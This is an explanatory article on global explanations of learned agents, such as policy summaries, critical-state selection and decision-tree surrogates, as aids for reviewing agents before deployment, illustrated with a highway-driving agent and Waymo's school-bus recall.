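# Global explanations of learned agent behaviour as a safety aid before deployment

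## What is a global explanation of an agent, and what decision is it for?

A global explanation of a learned agent describes how the agent tends to act across many situations. It can be a few minutes of selected clips, a set of readable rules or a page of text. A local explanation covers only one decision, such as why a car braked at a particular junction. Both belong to explainable reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to make trained agents' behaviour understandable to people. Some researchers in the field have proposed global explanations as a safety aid. The person who has to approve an agent would study the explanation before the agent is deployed.

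Learned agents need explaining because nobody writes down what they should do in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts it towards actions that score well. The result is usually a neural network, a large array of numbers, and people cannot tell from reading those numbers how the agent will, for example, drive in the rain.

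### How a driving agent learns

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, work with a simulated driver simple enough to describe almost completely. It controls one car on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*. Here that is a table with the position and velocity of its own car and of the four nearest vehicles ahead. (Strictly this is an observation, since the full state of the road includes vehicles that the table omits.) The agent then takes one of five *actions*: left, right, faster, slower or idle. The simulator moves every vehicle forward and returns a number, the *reward*:

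reward = −1 × (collision) + 0.4 × (speed score) + 0.1 × (lane score)

The collision term is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise. The speed score rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and the lane score rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. A step at full speed in the rightmost lane therefore earns 0.5.

The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Here it is a neural network that gives each of the five actions a probability. A *rollout* is one run of the agent in its environment, and its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions. Training aims for a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

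Many training methods also estimate *Q-values*. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the Q-value as the return expected from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a crash ends the run, and the car is at full speed in the right-hand lane. On an empty road, holding that speed for ever is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on, which sums to 5. Slowing to 20 metres per second for one step and then resuming full speed is worth 0.1 + 4.5, or 4.6, so the choice barely matters. If there is a vehicle in front and it brakes hard, holding speed causes a crash on the next step and is worth −0.5, while slowing down is still worth 4.6. The gap between the two actions grows from 0.4 to 5.1. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state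 like this, where the outcome depends heavily on which action the agent takes, a *critical state*.

Over the first million training steps, the highway-driving agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps survival had reached 0.85. After that the agent learned to speed up and collided more often. Its score kept rising because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties, so someone who looked only at the score would have missed the change.

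### Why explaining one decision is not enough

*A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) distinguishes global explanations, which describe an agent's overall strategy, from local ones, which explain its decision in one state. In a medical example from *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), a local explanation of a treatment policy gives the agent's reasons for prescribing a certain drug to a certain patient, while a global explanation shows which treatment each of a range of patients in different conditions would get.

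Global explanations come in several forms. A *policy summary* is a set of clips or states selected to convey the agent's behaviour. A *surrogate policy* is a simpler model that a person can read, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the agent. Some researchers instead build the agent itself from readable parts.

Local explanations are useful for investigating a single failure. *STACHE* (2025), a paper on local methods, gives the example of a taxi agent that generally performs well but then drives into a wall. Someone investigating that crash wants to know which features of the state led the agent to choose that action. Local explanations are less suited to finding a fault that lies in a pattern of behaviour.

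Waymo's driverless cars showed such a pattern in 2025. On 22 September, one of them slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the system sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car moved off.

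A local explanation of the September event could have given exactly this reason and been correct. It would still have described one odd misjudgement at one bus stop. That the misjudgement recurred, that it had appeared only with the new release and that 3,067 vehicles ran the affected software are facts about many encounters. Waymo's engineers found the pattern in October, when they analysed a rise in the rate at which the cars were passing stopped school buses. Only afterwards did the company identify the September event as the first known instance. An engineer might have guessed at the pattern from the single case, but to check the guess would have meant looking at other encounters, which is already a global inquiry. (Waymo's system has several components and is not a single learned policy. The point about patterns does not depend on that.)

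### Behaviour as a number

Rachum and colleagues complain that papers on explaining agents use the word "behaviour" without defining it, sometimes as a synonym for the whole policy. They propose defining a behaviour with a *behaviour measure*, which is any function *m* from policies to real numbers, written *m*: Π → ℝ, where Π is the set of possible policies. The larger *m*(π) is, the more strongly the policy π exhibits the behaviour.

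Their example of why this is needed is a music recommender with access to millions of songs. It works well, except that it answers 10% of all queries with *The Final Countdown* by Europe. No single one of those answers needs explaining, because the song is a good one, so the fault appears only across many queries. A suitable measure is the average probability, over a fixed collection of queries, that the recommender picks this song. For the faulty policy this is 0.1, and its operators can ask why it is so high.

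Rachum and colleagues measure a driving policy's tailgating by collecting observations in which the car ahead is close and averaging the probability that the policy does not slow down. If a policy slows with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in three such observations, its tailgating score is the average of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.3. Tailgating has the properties they want any behaviour to have. It consists of actions, recurs across runs, comes in degrees, and concerns only some situations (an empty road is irrelevant to tailgating).

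Anyone using this definition must decide which observations to average over, which is hard. Rachum and colleagues point out that a measure of overtaking built on cars 20 metres ahead would give a misleadingly low score to a driver who pulls out at 10 metres. Their measures also describe the tendency to act, not the consequences, so a tailgating score is not a crash rate. Reviewers also have to suspect a behaviour before they can measure it. A reviewer who has never thought of school buses will not write a measure involving them, which is one reason to want a summary that shows unexpected behaviour.

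### Where the idea of a strategy summary came from

In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) proposed summaries that describe in advance what an agent is likely to do in carefully selected situations. Earlier researchers had summarised plans or let users question a robot about its policy, but most work on explaining agents justified single decisions after the fact. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative proposals. At the same conference, Amir and Amir (2018) presented an algorithm that picks clips for such a summary, in *HIGHLIGHTS*.

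They argue for selection because human attention is limited. Nobody can review every situation that a self-driving car might meet, and even an experienced driver has probably never considered many of them, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front. Raw recordings are a poor substitute because viewers lose interest and may miss the moment that mattered, as in Amir and Amir's example of a car that sits in traffic for an hour.

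In 2018, Amir and colleagues hoped that summaries would help people choose between interchangeable systems, work alongside an agent such as a surgical robot, decide how much autonomy to grant an agent, and approve or reject a strategy. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) lists much the same uses. In a 2019 article, Amir and colleagues added the hypothesis that different purposes call for different summaries. For example, a reader looking for an agent's blind spots may need to see its most consequential moments, while a reader choosing between two agents may be better off seeing the moments where they disagree.

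### Four decisions

The decision whether to deploy a driverless car now falls under international regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show, with evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as built around a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

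A hospital choosing between two treatment policies, or a developer choosing between two versions of the same policy, needs to rank them. The ranking doesn't show whether either one is good enough to use.

**Where to permit autonomy.** Approval usually comes with limits. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation, meaning it drives without human help but only within set areas or conditions. Whoever sets these limits needs to know how the agent's behaviour varies with location and weather.

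Huang and colleagues use an imagined self-driving car to separate the decision about when a person should take over from the decision to deploy. The car's policy treats three situations as critical and stops in each: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One prospective passenger recognises that stopping at an empty crosswalk is a mistake and refuses to ride. Another accepts the car but notices from the same list that it doesn't include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and stays ready to take the controls if one appears.

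The human working with an agent can also make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport-accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash. The assistant was wrong about the bus's signals, not about the car's software, so knowing how the agent usually behaves might not have prevented the mistake.

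Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that anyone who tests an explanation should first fix its purpose and audience, because an explanation that helps a researcher debug an agent may not help an end user decide how much to trust it. They also want the test to measure what people can do with the explanation rather than whether they feel they understood it, which is subjective.

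### Four claims, and the evidence each needs

A reviewer who has studied a global explanation might come away believing any of four things. For the highway driver they could read as follows:

- A flaw exists: "It sometimes changes lane into another car."
- One agent is better than another: "The version from four million steps is safer than the final one."
- The agent typically acts in a certain way: "It keeps right and slows down when the gap closes."
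- Serious failures are absent, or rarer than a stated rate: "It crashes in fewer than one run in ten thousand."

One confirmed case is enough to establish that an agent has a flaw. Rachum and colleagues did this with six observations in which their driving agent steered or accelerated into a crash within two time steps. Because they chose the cases by hand, the six can't be used to estimate how often such crashes happen. A genuine recording is evidence by itself, provided that the situation could arise in use and the viewer can recognise the action as wrong. If the explanation is a written rule or a sentence, the reviewer has to run the agent to check it, since the error may be in the description rather than the agent. A confirmed flaw can justify refusing to deploy the agent if it is grave enough.

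Showing that one agent is better than another requires a stated criterion and a fair trial, in which both agents run under the same conditions often enough to separate a real difference from luck. The result can depend on the criterion. For example, during the last phase of its training, the highway driver earned more of its own reward but also had more collisions.

To support claims about an agent's typical conduct, an explanation should sample situations in roughly the proportions the agent will meet in use, and it should be tested on situations it left out. Amir and colleagues suggested in 2019 that researchers ask people to predict the agent's action in unseen scenarios, and score common states and important states separately. Gyevnar and Towers recommend similar prediction tasks but warn that the next action can be easy to guess. If a driving agent idles in nine states out of ten, a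 person who always answers "idle" is right 90% of the time without knowing what the agent does in the tenth. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) finds that summaries built by grouping similar states often lack any formal check on how well they apply to new situations.

The claim that serious failures are absent is the most demanding, and the closest to what a regulator means by "no unreasonable risk". Showing that such failures never occur requires a proof, or an exhaustive check, that covers every situation within a defined range. Putting a bound on their rate requires a definition of failure, a description of the conditions, and a count of both the failures and the occasions on which one could have occurred. Sampling statistics determine how many occasions are enough. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who hears that a car has driven a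 million miles without causing an accident. She learns something about the overall accident rate, but not which situations the car still cannot handle.

The school-bus fault shows how much can depend on this kind of claim. Waymo validated a software fix, installed it on every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025 and said that the cars would now stay stopped. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the company declared it complete. The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta had documented another six. These violations prove that the flaw exists, but the regulator would also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met to calculate a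 rate.

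## How does an algorithm choose which moments of behaviour to show?

A trained agent can produce hours of recordings, but a reviewer can watch only a few minutes of them. A policy summary made of clips therefore depends on the rule that selects them. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 29 works on summarising policies. Thirteen of them select sequences of behaviour and eight select single critical states. Many of the rules score each moment and keep those with the highest scores. The best known is HIGHLIGHTS, from 2018, and researchers still compare new methods with it. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on written summaries, uses it as the baseline in its user study.

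### Ranking states by what is at stake

Amir and Amir score each state by how much the choice of action matters there. The *importance* of a state *s* is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

Both the maximum and the minimum run over the actions *a* available in *s*. For the highway driver, importance was 0.4 on an empty road and 5.1 behind a braking vehicle. A motorway exit is important in this sense because missing it means a long detour, while a turning in a city usually isn't because the next one gives a similar arrival time. The measure is older than HIGHLIGHTS. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and researchers later used it to decide when a teacher program should advise a student program.

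HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and builds the summary as it goes:

1. At each time step the agent acts, and the algorithm adds the state and action to a buffer that holds the last 40 steps.
2. The algorithm computes the importance of the current state from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary still has room, the state enters. If the summary is full, the state enters only if its importance exceeds the lowest in the summary, and the clip with that lowest score drops out.
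4. Ten steps after a state enters, the algorithm saves the buffer as its clip. The viewer sees 29 steps before the state, the state itself and ten steps after it.
5. For 50 steps after a state enters, the algorithm considers no other state, so that clips do not overlap.

Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations of the game Ms. Pac-Man and showed viewers five clips from them, each 40 states long. They used clips because viewers learn little from a single state, just as they would from one second of footage from a self-driving car.

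Suppose the five clips in a summary have importance scores of 3, 8, 12, 20 and 41. A new state scoring 15 replaces the clip scoring 3. A later state scoring 6 is not added, because the lowest score in the summary is now 8.

The 50-step wait can make the algorithm miss important states. If a state enters the summary at step 100 and a far more important one comes at step 130, the algorithm skips the second. The clip of the first ends at step 110, so it doesn't show the second either. A common kind of situation can still be picked in a later simulation, but a one-off event is lost.

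The top-scoring moments may also resemble each other. In Ms. Pac-Man, they could all show a ghost about to catch the player. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares a new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important, so less important but unusual moments can stay in the summary. It needs a measure of distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between their lists of features. With the original five clips, a state scoring 15 stays out if its nearest neighbour is the clip scoring 41, while a state scoring 5 gets in if its nearest neighbour is the clip scoring 3.

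Neither version measures whether the agent acted well. Amir and Amir wanted summaries to include failures as well as successes, unlike scouting videos, which show an athlete's best plays. But their formula makes some failures hard to catch. Once a crash is unavoidable, every action has a similarly low value, so the state's importance is close to zero. In a state with high importance, an agent that always takes its highest-valued action is taking the one it estimates to be clearly best. The clip will show a mistake only if the choice does matter and the agent's estimates rank the wrong action highest.

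The formula is also sensitive to the number of actions. A long list of actions will include a terrible one in almost every situation, even if the agent would never take it. A car, for example, can nearly always steer off the road. Some later researchers therefore use the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is large only when one action is clearly better than all the others.

### Two definitions of a critical state

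Huang and colleagues, also in 2018, gave two formal definitions of a critical state, each with a threshold *t* that the designer sets.

The first uses only the policy and counts a state as critical if the *entropy* of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*) summed over the actions, is below a threshold *t*. Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action in that state and highest when it takes all actions equally often, so low entropy means a strong preference. This works only if the agent behaves randomly when the choice of action doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce an agent that nearly always takes the same action in a given state, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by training with Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards randomness as well as return.

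The second definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if

max Q(*s*, *a*) − mean Q(*s*, *a*) > *t*

The left-hand side estimates how much worse a random action would be than the best one. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable than the one based on entropy, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator, such as limits that cut extreme actions down to the same value.

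Subtracting the mean action value from the best, instead of the minimum, can change a state's score a great deal. Huang and colleagues' driving agent could change its steering by any amount within a range, which they divided into 200 actions solely to compute the scores. Suppose 199 of these actions are worth 10 and one is worth −100. The HIGHLIGHTS score, which uses the minimum, is 110, but the score using the mean is only 0.55. If instead one action is worth 10 and the other 199 are worth −100, the HIGHLIGHTS score is still 110, but the score using the mean is 109.45. Using the mean therefore gives a much higher score to a state where only one action avoids failure than to a state where only one action causes it.

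To make a summary, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy, took the 10% with the highest scores and sorted them into ten clusters of similar states. They showed the most critical state from each cluster.

Comparing the states that the agent treats as critical with those that a human expert does can reveal three kinds of error. A *false positive* is a state that only the agent treats as critical, such as one where it strongly favours slowing down although the car in front is far away. A *false negative* is a state that only the human treats as critical, such as a red light at which the agent has no strong preference for stopping. In a *wrong action* error, both treat the state as critical but the agent does the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues argue that any of these errors can be a reason not to deploy. They leave open what to do about a policy that scores well in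 training despite such errors, but they suspect that it shouldn't be trusted because it will probably fail in unfamiliar situations.

### A dangerous state that the scores miss

A hypothetical driving agent can brake, keep speed or swerve. The table gives the values of these actions in three situations, along with both importance scores. The agent's estimates are correct in the first two situations but badly wrong in the third, where a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing.

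| Situation | Brake | Keep speed | Swerve | Best − worst | Best − mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Car ahead braking | 9 | −50 | −20 | 59 | 29.3 |
| Pedestrian, true values | 9 | −100 | −40 | 109 | 52.7 |
| Pedestrian, agent's estimates | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

The agent keeps its speed because that action has its highest estimate, 9.9, and hits the pedestrian. Scores based on the true values would have put this state at the top of the list, but the agent's own estimates give the state an importance of 0.5, the same as an open road.

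HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the pedestrian clip. The clip might enter while the summary still had room, but five encounters with braking cars, each scoring 59, would fill all five places, and a state scoring 0.5 could not replace any of them. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV has a small chance of including the clip, which could survive if it entered early and no higher-scoring state resembled it. If it arrived later and its nearest neighbour was an open-road clip, it would stay out, because both score 0.5 and a tie doesn't trigger a replacement.

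Both of Huang and colleagues' definitions also miss the state in front of the pedestrian. The second excludes it at any threshold above 0.27. For the first, suppose the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, as agents trained to value randomness roughly do. The entropy is then 1.08 both on the open road and in front of the pedestrian, out of a possible 1.10, and almost zero behind the braking car. The agent would brake for the pedestrian only 32% of the time, but the first definition would treat the state as unimportant because the entropy is high.

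The same mistaken estimates cause the collision and keep the reviewer from seeing it, so the score fails where the reviewer most needs it. Amir and Amir noted in 2018 that a weak agent may not recognise the states that people consider important, and suggested combining the importance values of several agents. That would help only if at least one of those agents had learned about pedestrians.

The clustering step could make matters worse, because Huang and colleagues measure similarity using the activations of the network's last hidden layer. If a network has not learned to tell a road with a pedestrian from an empty one, the two will probably end up in the same cluster.

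These scores do help reveal some serious errors. Suppose the agent had estimated −100 for braking and 9 for keeping speed. It would still hit the pedestrian, but the state would have an importance of at least 109 and would appear in the summary. The method can reveal a mistake in a state that is important according to the agent's estimates, but it tends to miss a danger that the agent considers harmless.

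### Can a missing state warn the reader?

Huang and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the human can notice what is missing. They divide the situations a deployed agent may meet into three cases. If the human doesn't consider a state critical, the agent's action there hardly matters. If the human and the agent both consider it critical, the human has already seen and approved what the agent does. If only the human considers it critical, the human can see that it is missing from the agent's set and should take control. The second passenger in their imagined car reasoned this way.

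This asks a lot of the reader, which Huang and colleagues call the main drawback of their approach. The reader has to know the task well enough to list its dangers, and has to generalise from the few states shown to the others that the agent treats as critical. For example, if the summary includes a pedestrian on a marked crossing, the reader has to decide whether the agent would also treat a child stepping out between parked cars as critical. Even in the simple game of Pong, participants in Huang and colleagues' first study did not rate a policy significantly lower when one of its critical states was missing.

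A short summary also leaves out most dangers, whatever the agent has learned. If each state shows one situation, a reviewer with a list of 30 dangerous situations will find at least 20 of them missing from a summary of ten states. A situation involving a pedestrian, for example, may be missing because no pedestrian appeared in the recorded runs or because other states scored higher. Only some of the gaps will reflect a fault in the agent.

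The reviewer also can't tell from a low score what the agent will do. If its estimates had been 9.9 for braking and 9.6 for keeping speed, the pedestrian would have had the same low importance, but the car would have stopped. The reviewer can find out only by putting a pedestrian in front of the car in simulation. Someone with a simulator and a good list of dangers can test the ones that a summary leaves out. A passenger can at least stay ready to take the wheel, as Huang and colleagues intend, but a driverless car may have nobody who can do so.

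### Choosing examples from which a reader can learn the policy

Importance scores take no account of what a viewer will infer from the clips. *Machine teaching* does. It treats the summary as a lesson and selects the examples from which a modelled student would best reconstruct the policy. Sandy Huang, David Held and colleagues applied the idea to robots in 2017. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, state the problem as choosing a set *T* of *k* state–action pairs that maximises

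ρ(π̂(*T*, *M*), π*)

where π* is the agent's policy, *M* is the model of the reader, π̂(*T*, *M*) is the policy that such a reader would reconstruct from *T*, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

Lage and colleagues tried two models of the reader. One infers the agent's goals and then works out what an agent with those goals would do. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which recovers a reward function from behaviour. The model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so each choice the agent makes rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose braking leads to 2 units of progress and no collision, while keeping speed leads to 5 units and one collision. If the agent brakes, then

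2*w*ₚ ≥ 5*w*ₚ + *w*꜀

where *w*ₚ is the weight on progress and *w*꜀ the weight on collisions. It follows that *w*꜀ ≤ −3*w*ₚ, so the agent treats a collision as at least as bad as losing three units of progress. A second clip that puts the cost at two units or more would add nothing. The selection algorithm, SCOT, keeps adding the run that contributes most new constraints until the summary covers all those that the policy implies. Lage and colleagues modified it to produce summaries of a fixed length.

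The other modelled reader imitates. It predicts that the agent will act in a new situation as it did in similar ones in the summary, without using any idea of the agent's goal. Lage and colleagues represent this as a network of states in which similar states have stronger links and known actions spread along them. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions for states outside the summary.

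A summary made for one kind of reader can be almost useless to the other. Lage and colleagues tested this with simulated readers on a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man maze and a simulator of HIV treatment. With the grid summaries they later showed to people, the simulated imitator predicted 63% of the unseen actions from its own summary but 24% from the one made for the goal-inferring reader. The goal-inferring reader predicted 91% from its own summary and 20% from the imitator's, which is no better than guessing. In a companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV treatment that held up better with the wrong reader, but none for the grid. The mismatch matters in practice because people use both kinds of reasoning, sometimes on the same task.

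Machine teaching doesn't rank states by the agent's Q-values, so a summary could include the pedestrian. But including it would add little, because if the pedestrian is one of 10,000 states, a reader who predicts it wrongly loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Inferring the agent's goals may also mislead the reader. Someone who has learned from the braking clips that the agent avoids collisions will expect it to brake for pedestrians as well. The agent's reward does penalise hitting them, but the agent has misjudged what its action will lead to. SCOT assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward, so it doesn't account for an agent that has sensible goals but misjudges the results of its actions.

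### Showing where two agents disagree

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) explain why separate summaries of two agents can fail to help someone choose between them. Two competent agents will often rate the same states as most important and act identically in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents act differently in many other states. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what the other agent would have done in each.

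The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm runs two agents together. One agent, the Leader, controls the simulation, and at every step the program checks what action the other, the Disagreer, would take. When the two agents choose different actions, the program gives the Disagreer control for a few steps and records the result. It then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the Leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

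Many disagreements are trivial. Two agents may overtake a car on different sides, each rating the other's choice as poor, and end up in the same place a few seconds later. Amitai and Amir therefore score a disagreement by comparing the states it leads to. They rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, take the highest as that agent's valuation of a state, and add the two agents' valuations together. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between the totals for the two final states, so the two ways of overtaking score zero. If the agents rate the Leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.7 − 0.5, or 1.2.

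For their highway driver, Amitai and Amir ran ten simulations, let the Disagreer continue for ten steps each time, and kept five clips of 20 states. They limited the overlap between clips to five states.

A second agent can expose the pedestrian error if it has learned to brake for pedestrians, because the two agents will then disagree and the program will record both outcomes. The clip may still be left out of the summary, since selection depends on the agents' value estimates for the states that follow, and Amitai and Amir acknowledge that these estimates may be flawed. If both agents have the same gap in their training, they will both keep their speed and the program will record no disagreement.

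The method is suited to comparing successive versions of one agent, when a developer wants to know what an update has changed. Five clips can show that the versions differ and what the difference leads to, but not which version is safer overall, because the algorithm picks the most extreme cases. The program compiles a full list of disagreements before it selects any clips, and that list would at least show how often the versions disagree in those simulations.

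### Letting the reviewer query the recordings

All of these methods choose the moments for the viewer. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets viewers describe what they want to see and searches a library of recorded runs for matching clips. Viewers can refine the description after watching the results.

An expert first defines *predicates*, statements that are true or false of each frame, such as "the agent is in lane 1" or "the agent is behind another car". The user then uses menus to choose how the clip should start, how it should end and what should be true in between. The driving version allows 30,000 queries. In early trials, Amitai and colleagues let people write requests in their own words, but requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", for an agent playing the game Frogger, were too vague for the system to use.

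The program translates each query into a form of *linear temporal logic*, a language for describing how things change over time. For example,

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

describes a clip that starts with the agent in lane 1 behind another car. From the next frame (X), it stays behind a car until (U) it reaches lane 4. The program reads the recording forwards to find where a match ends and then backwards to find where it began. In Amitai and colleagues' tests this search took about a fifth of a second on average. The system then shows up to four matching clips, chosen at random, and offers more if they exist.

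ASQ-IT uses no Q-values and treats the agent as a black box, so the agent's mistaken estimates can't cause it to leave out the pedestrian. The reviewer would find the collision if the library contained one, an expert had defined a predicate for pedestrians, and the reviewer thought to ask about them. ASQ-IT also chooses clips at random, so four matches are a small, fair sample of what the agent did in such situations in the library, whereas a HIGHLIGHTS summary contains only extremes. With enough matches, a reviewer could begin to support a claim about how the agent typically behaves in those situations.

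What a reviewer can find is limited by the predicates and by which events happened in the recorded runs. Amitai and colleagues asked users which situations they would like to see, and their answers included obstacles on the road, merging lanes, emergency vehicles and other cars braking. A safety reviewer would want to see these situations, but the researchers describe them as complex or impossible to express in the logic. One participant asked for clips that ended in a particular lane, partly to see whether the agent would crash on the way. The experimenter explained that the system returns only clips that satisfy the query, so it would never show the agent failing to reach that lane. Leaving the end of the query blank allows the system to return such failures too.

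### Newer ways of scoring states and runs

Research in 2025 and 2026 has produced new scores, although most of them serve purposes other than finding faults before deployment. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank whole runs in *Know your Trajectory*. They multiply the gap between the best and worst Q-values by a second term and average the result over the run. The best second term they tried uses the agent's own estimate of each state's value to measure how close the agent is to its goal. They tested the score on good and bad runs collected throughout training. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Ranking by the Q-value gap alone selected runs that earned an average of 117 and used all 1,000 steps allowed.

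This is useful for showing what an agent does at its best, but a safety reviewer wants to see its worst behaviour. Runs that go wrong tend to have low estimated values and so rank low. Clifford and colleagues' next step is more promising for safety. They take the best run, forbid the agent's chosen action at each state in turn, and let the agent continue from a different action. The simulator then shows what the alternative leads to, regardless of the agent's Q-values. In the pedestrian example, this test would reveal that braking was worth 9 and keeping speed −100. However, they apply it only to a top-ranked run, and the run with the collision is unlikely to be one.

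Two papers apply the idea of critical states to agents built on language models, with the aim of improving training. One of them, *CARL* (2025), reports that critical states have clearly higher entropy than others, because several next steps look plausible to the agent. Huang and colleagues' first definition instead treats low entropy as the sign of a critical state. The difference may come from training, since Huang and colleagues' agents earned a reward for acting randomly whenever the choice didn't matter. A designer therefore can't reuse an entropy threshold on another type of agent without checking what entropy indicates in that agent. Reversing the rule to flag high entropy wouldn't fix the driving example either, because it would flag every stretch of open road as well as the pedestrian.

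*Critical-State RL* (2026), which concerns agents that use software tools over several turns, applies the term "critical state" to a class of situations, such as those in which a function the agent needs is missing. A class qualifies only if the environment or an outside judge can supply a label for it within a few turns. The label gives the trainer a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own estimates.

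Summarising each agent separately can also misrepresent what a group of agents does together. Suppose two robots each choose between the left and right doors of a warehouse. In 45% of runs the first goes left and the second right, in another 45% they do the reverse, and in 10% both go left. Each robot uses the left door 55% of the time, so a summary of each robot's most likely choice would show both going left, which happens in only 10% of runs. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) raises this objection to showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately, and proposes summaries that include the cooperation between agents.

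*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) comes closest to addressing the blind spot. For agents that learn by imitating an expert, it identifies states in which a small error in the action has large consequences. A second network, the adversary, learns to disturb the agent's actions slightly in ways that do the most damage. The score comes from the adversary's *critic*, a network that learns to estimate the outcome of each action during these disturbed runs. An agent's own values can rate a state as safe because the agent has seldom made a mistake there, but the adversary is trained to cause such mistakes. However, the method scores only states in the expert's demonstrations, so a state with a pedestrian gets no score if the demonstrations include no pedestrians. Other methods calculate what is at stake from a model of the environment, and they belong with the search for rare failures.

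## Can a policy be rewritten as rules that people can read?

Someone who watches selected clips has to work out the rule behind them. A surrogate policy gives a rule directly, so a reader can look up its action in a situation that no clip shows. Saulières lists 34 works that build surrogates of trained agents. Half use decision trees, and nine use graphs.

A *decision tree* is a set of yes-or-no questions about the state, in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. A tree for the highway driver might start with the question of whether the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away. If it is, the next question might be whether that vehicle is moving more slowly than the agent's car, and a second yes might lead to the action "slower". The questions and actions are the tree's *nodes*, and the number of nodes is the usual measure of its size.

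### Training a tree to copy a network

*Policy distillation* means training a simpler model to imitate a neural policy. The obvious method is to record the network's rollouts and train a decision tree to predict the network's action in each recorded state. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to states that the recordings don't cover. Suppose the network always stays 30 metres behind the car ahead. A tree that brakes slightly late may end up 12 metres behind it, a distance missing from its training data, and its next mistake may be worse.

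DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm from 2011, solves this by collecting examples from the copy's own runs:

1. Run the network and record each state with the action that the network takes.
2. Train a tree to predict the action from the state.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches, including those that its mistakes lead to.
4. Look up the network's action in each of these states and add the new pairs to the data.
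5. Train a new tree on all the data collected so far, and return to step 3.

In the example, step 3 produces states 12 metres behind another car, step 4 labels them with the action the network would take, and the next tree learns how to recover. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, for which good tree-building algorithms already exist.

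### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all mismatches between the copy and the network as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that doesn't. It gives each state the weight

*w*(*s*) = V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

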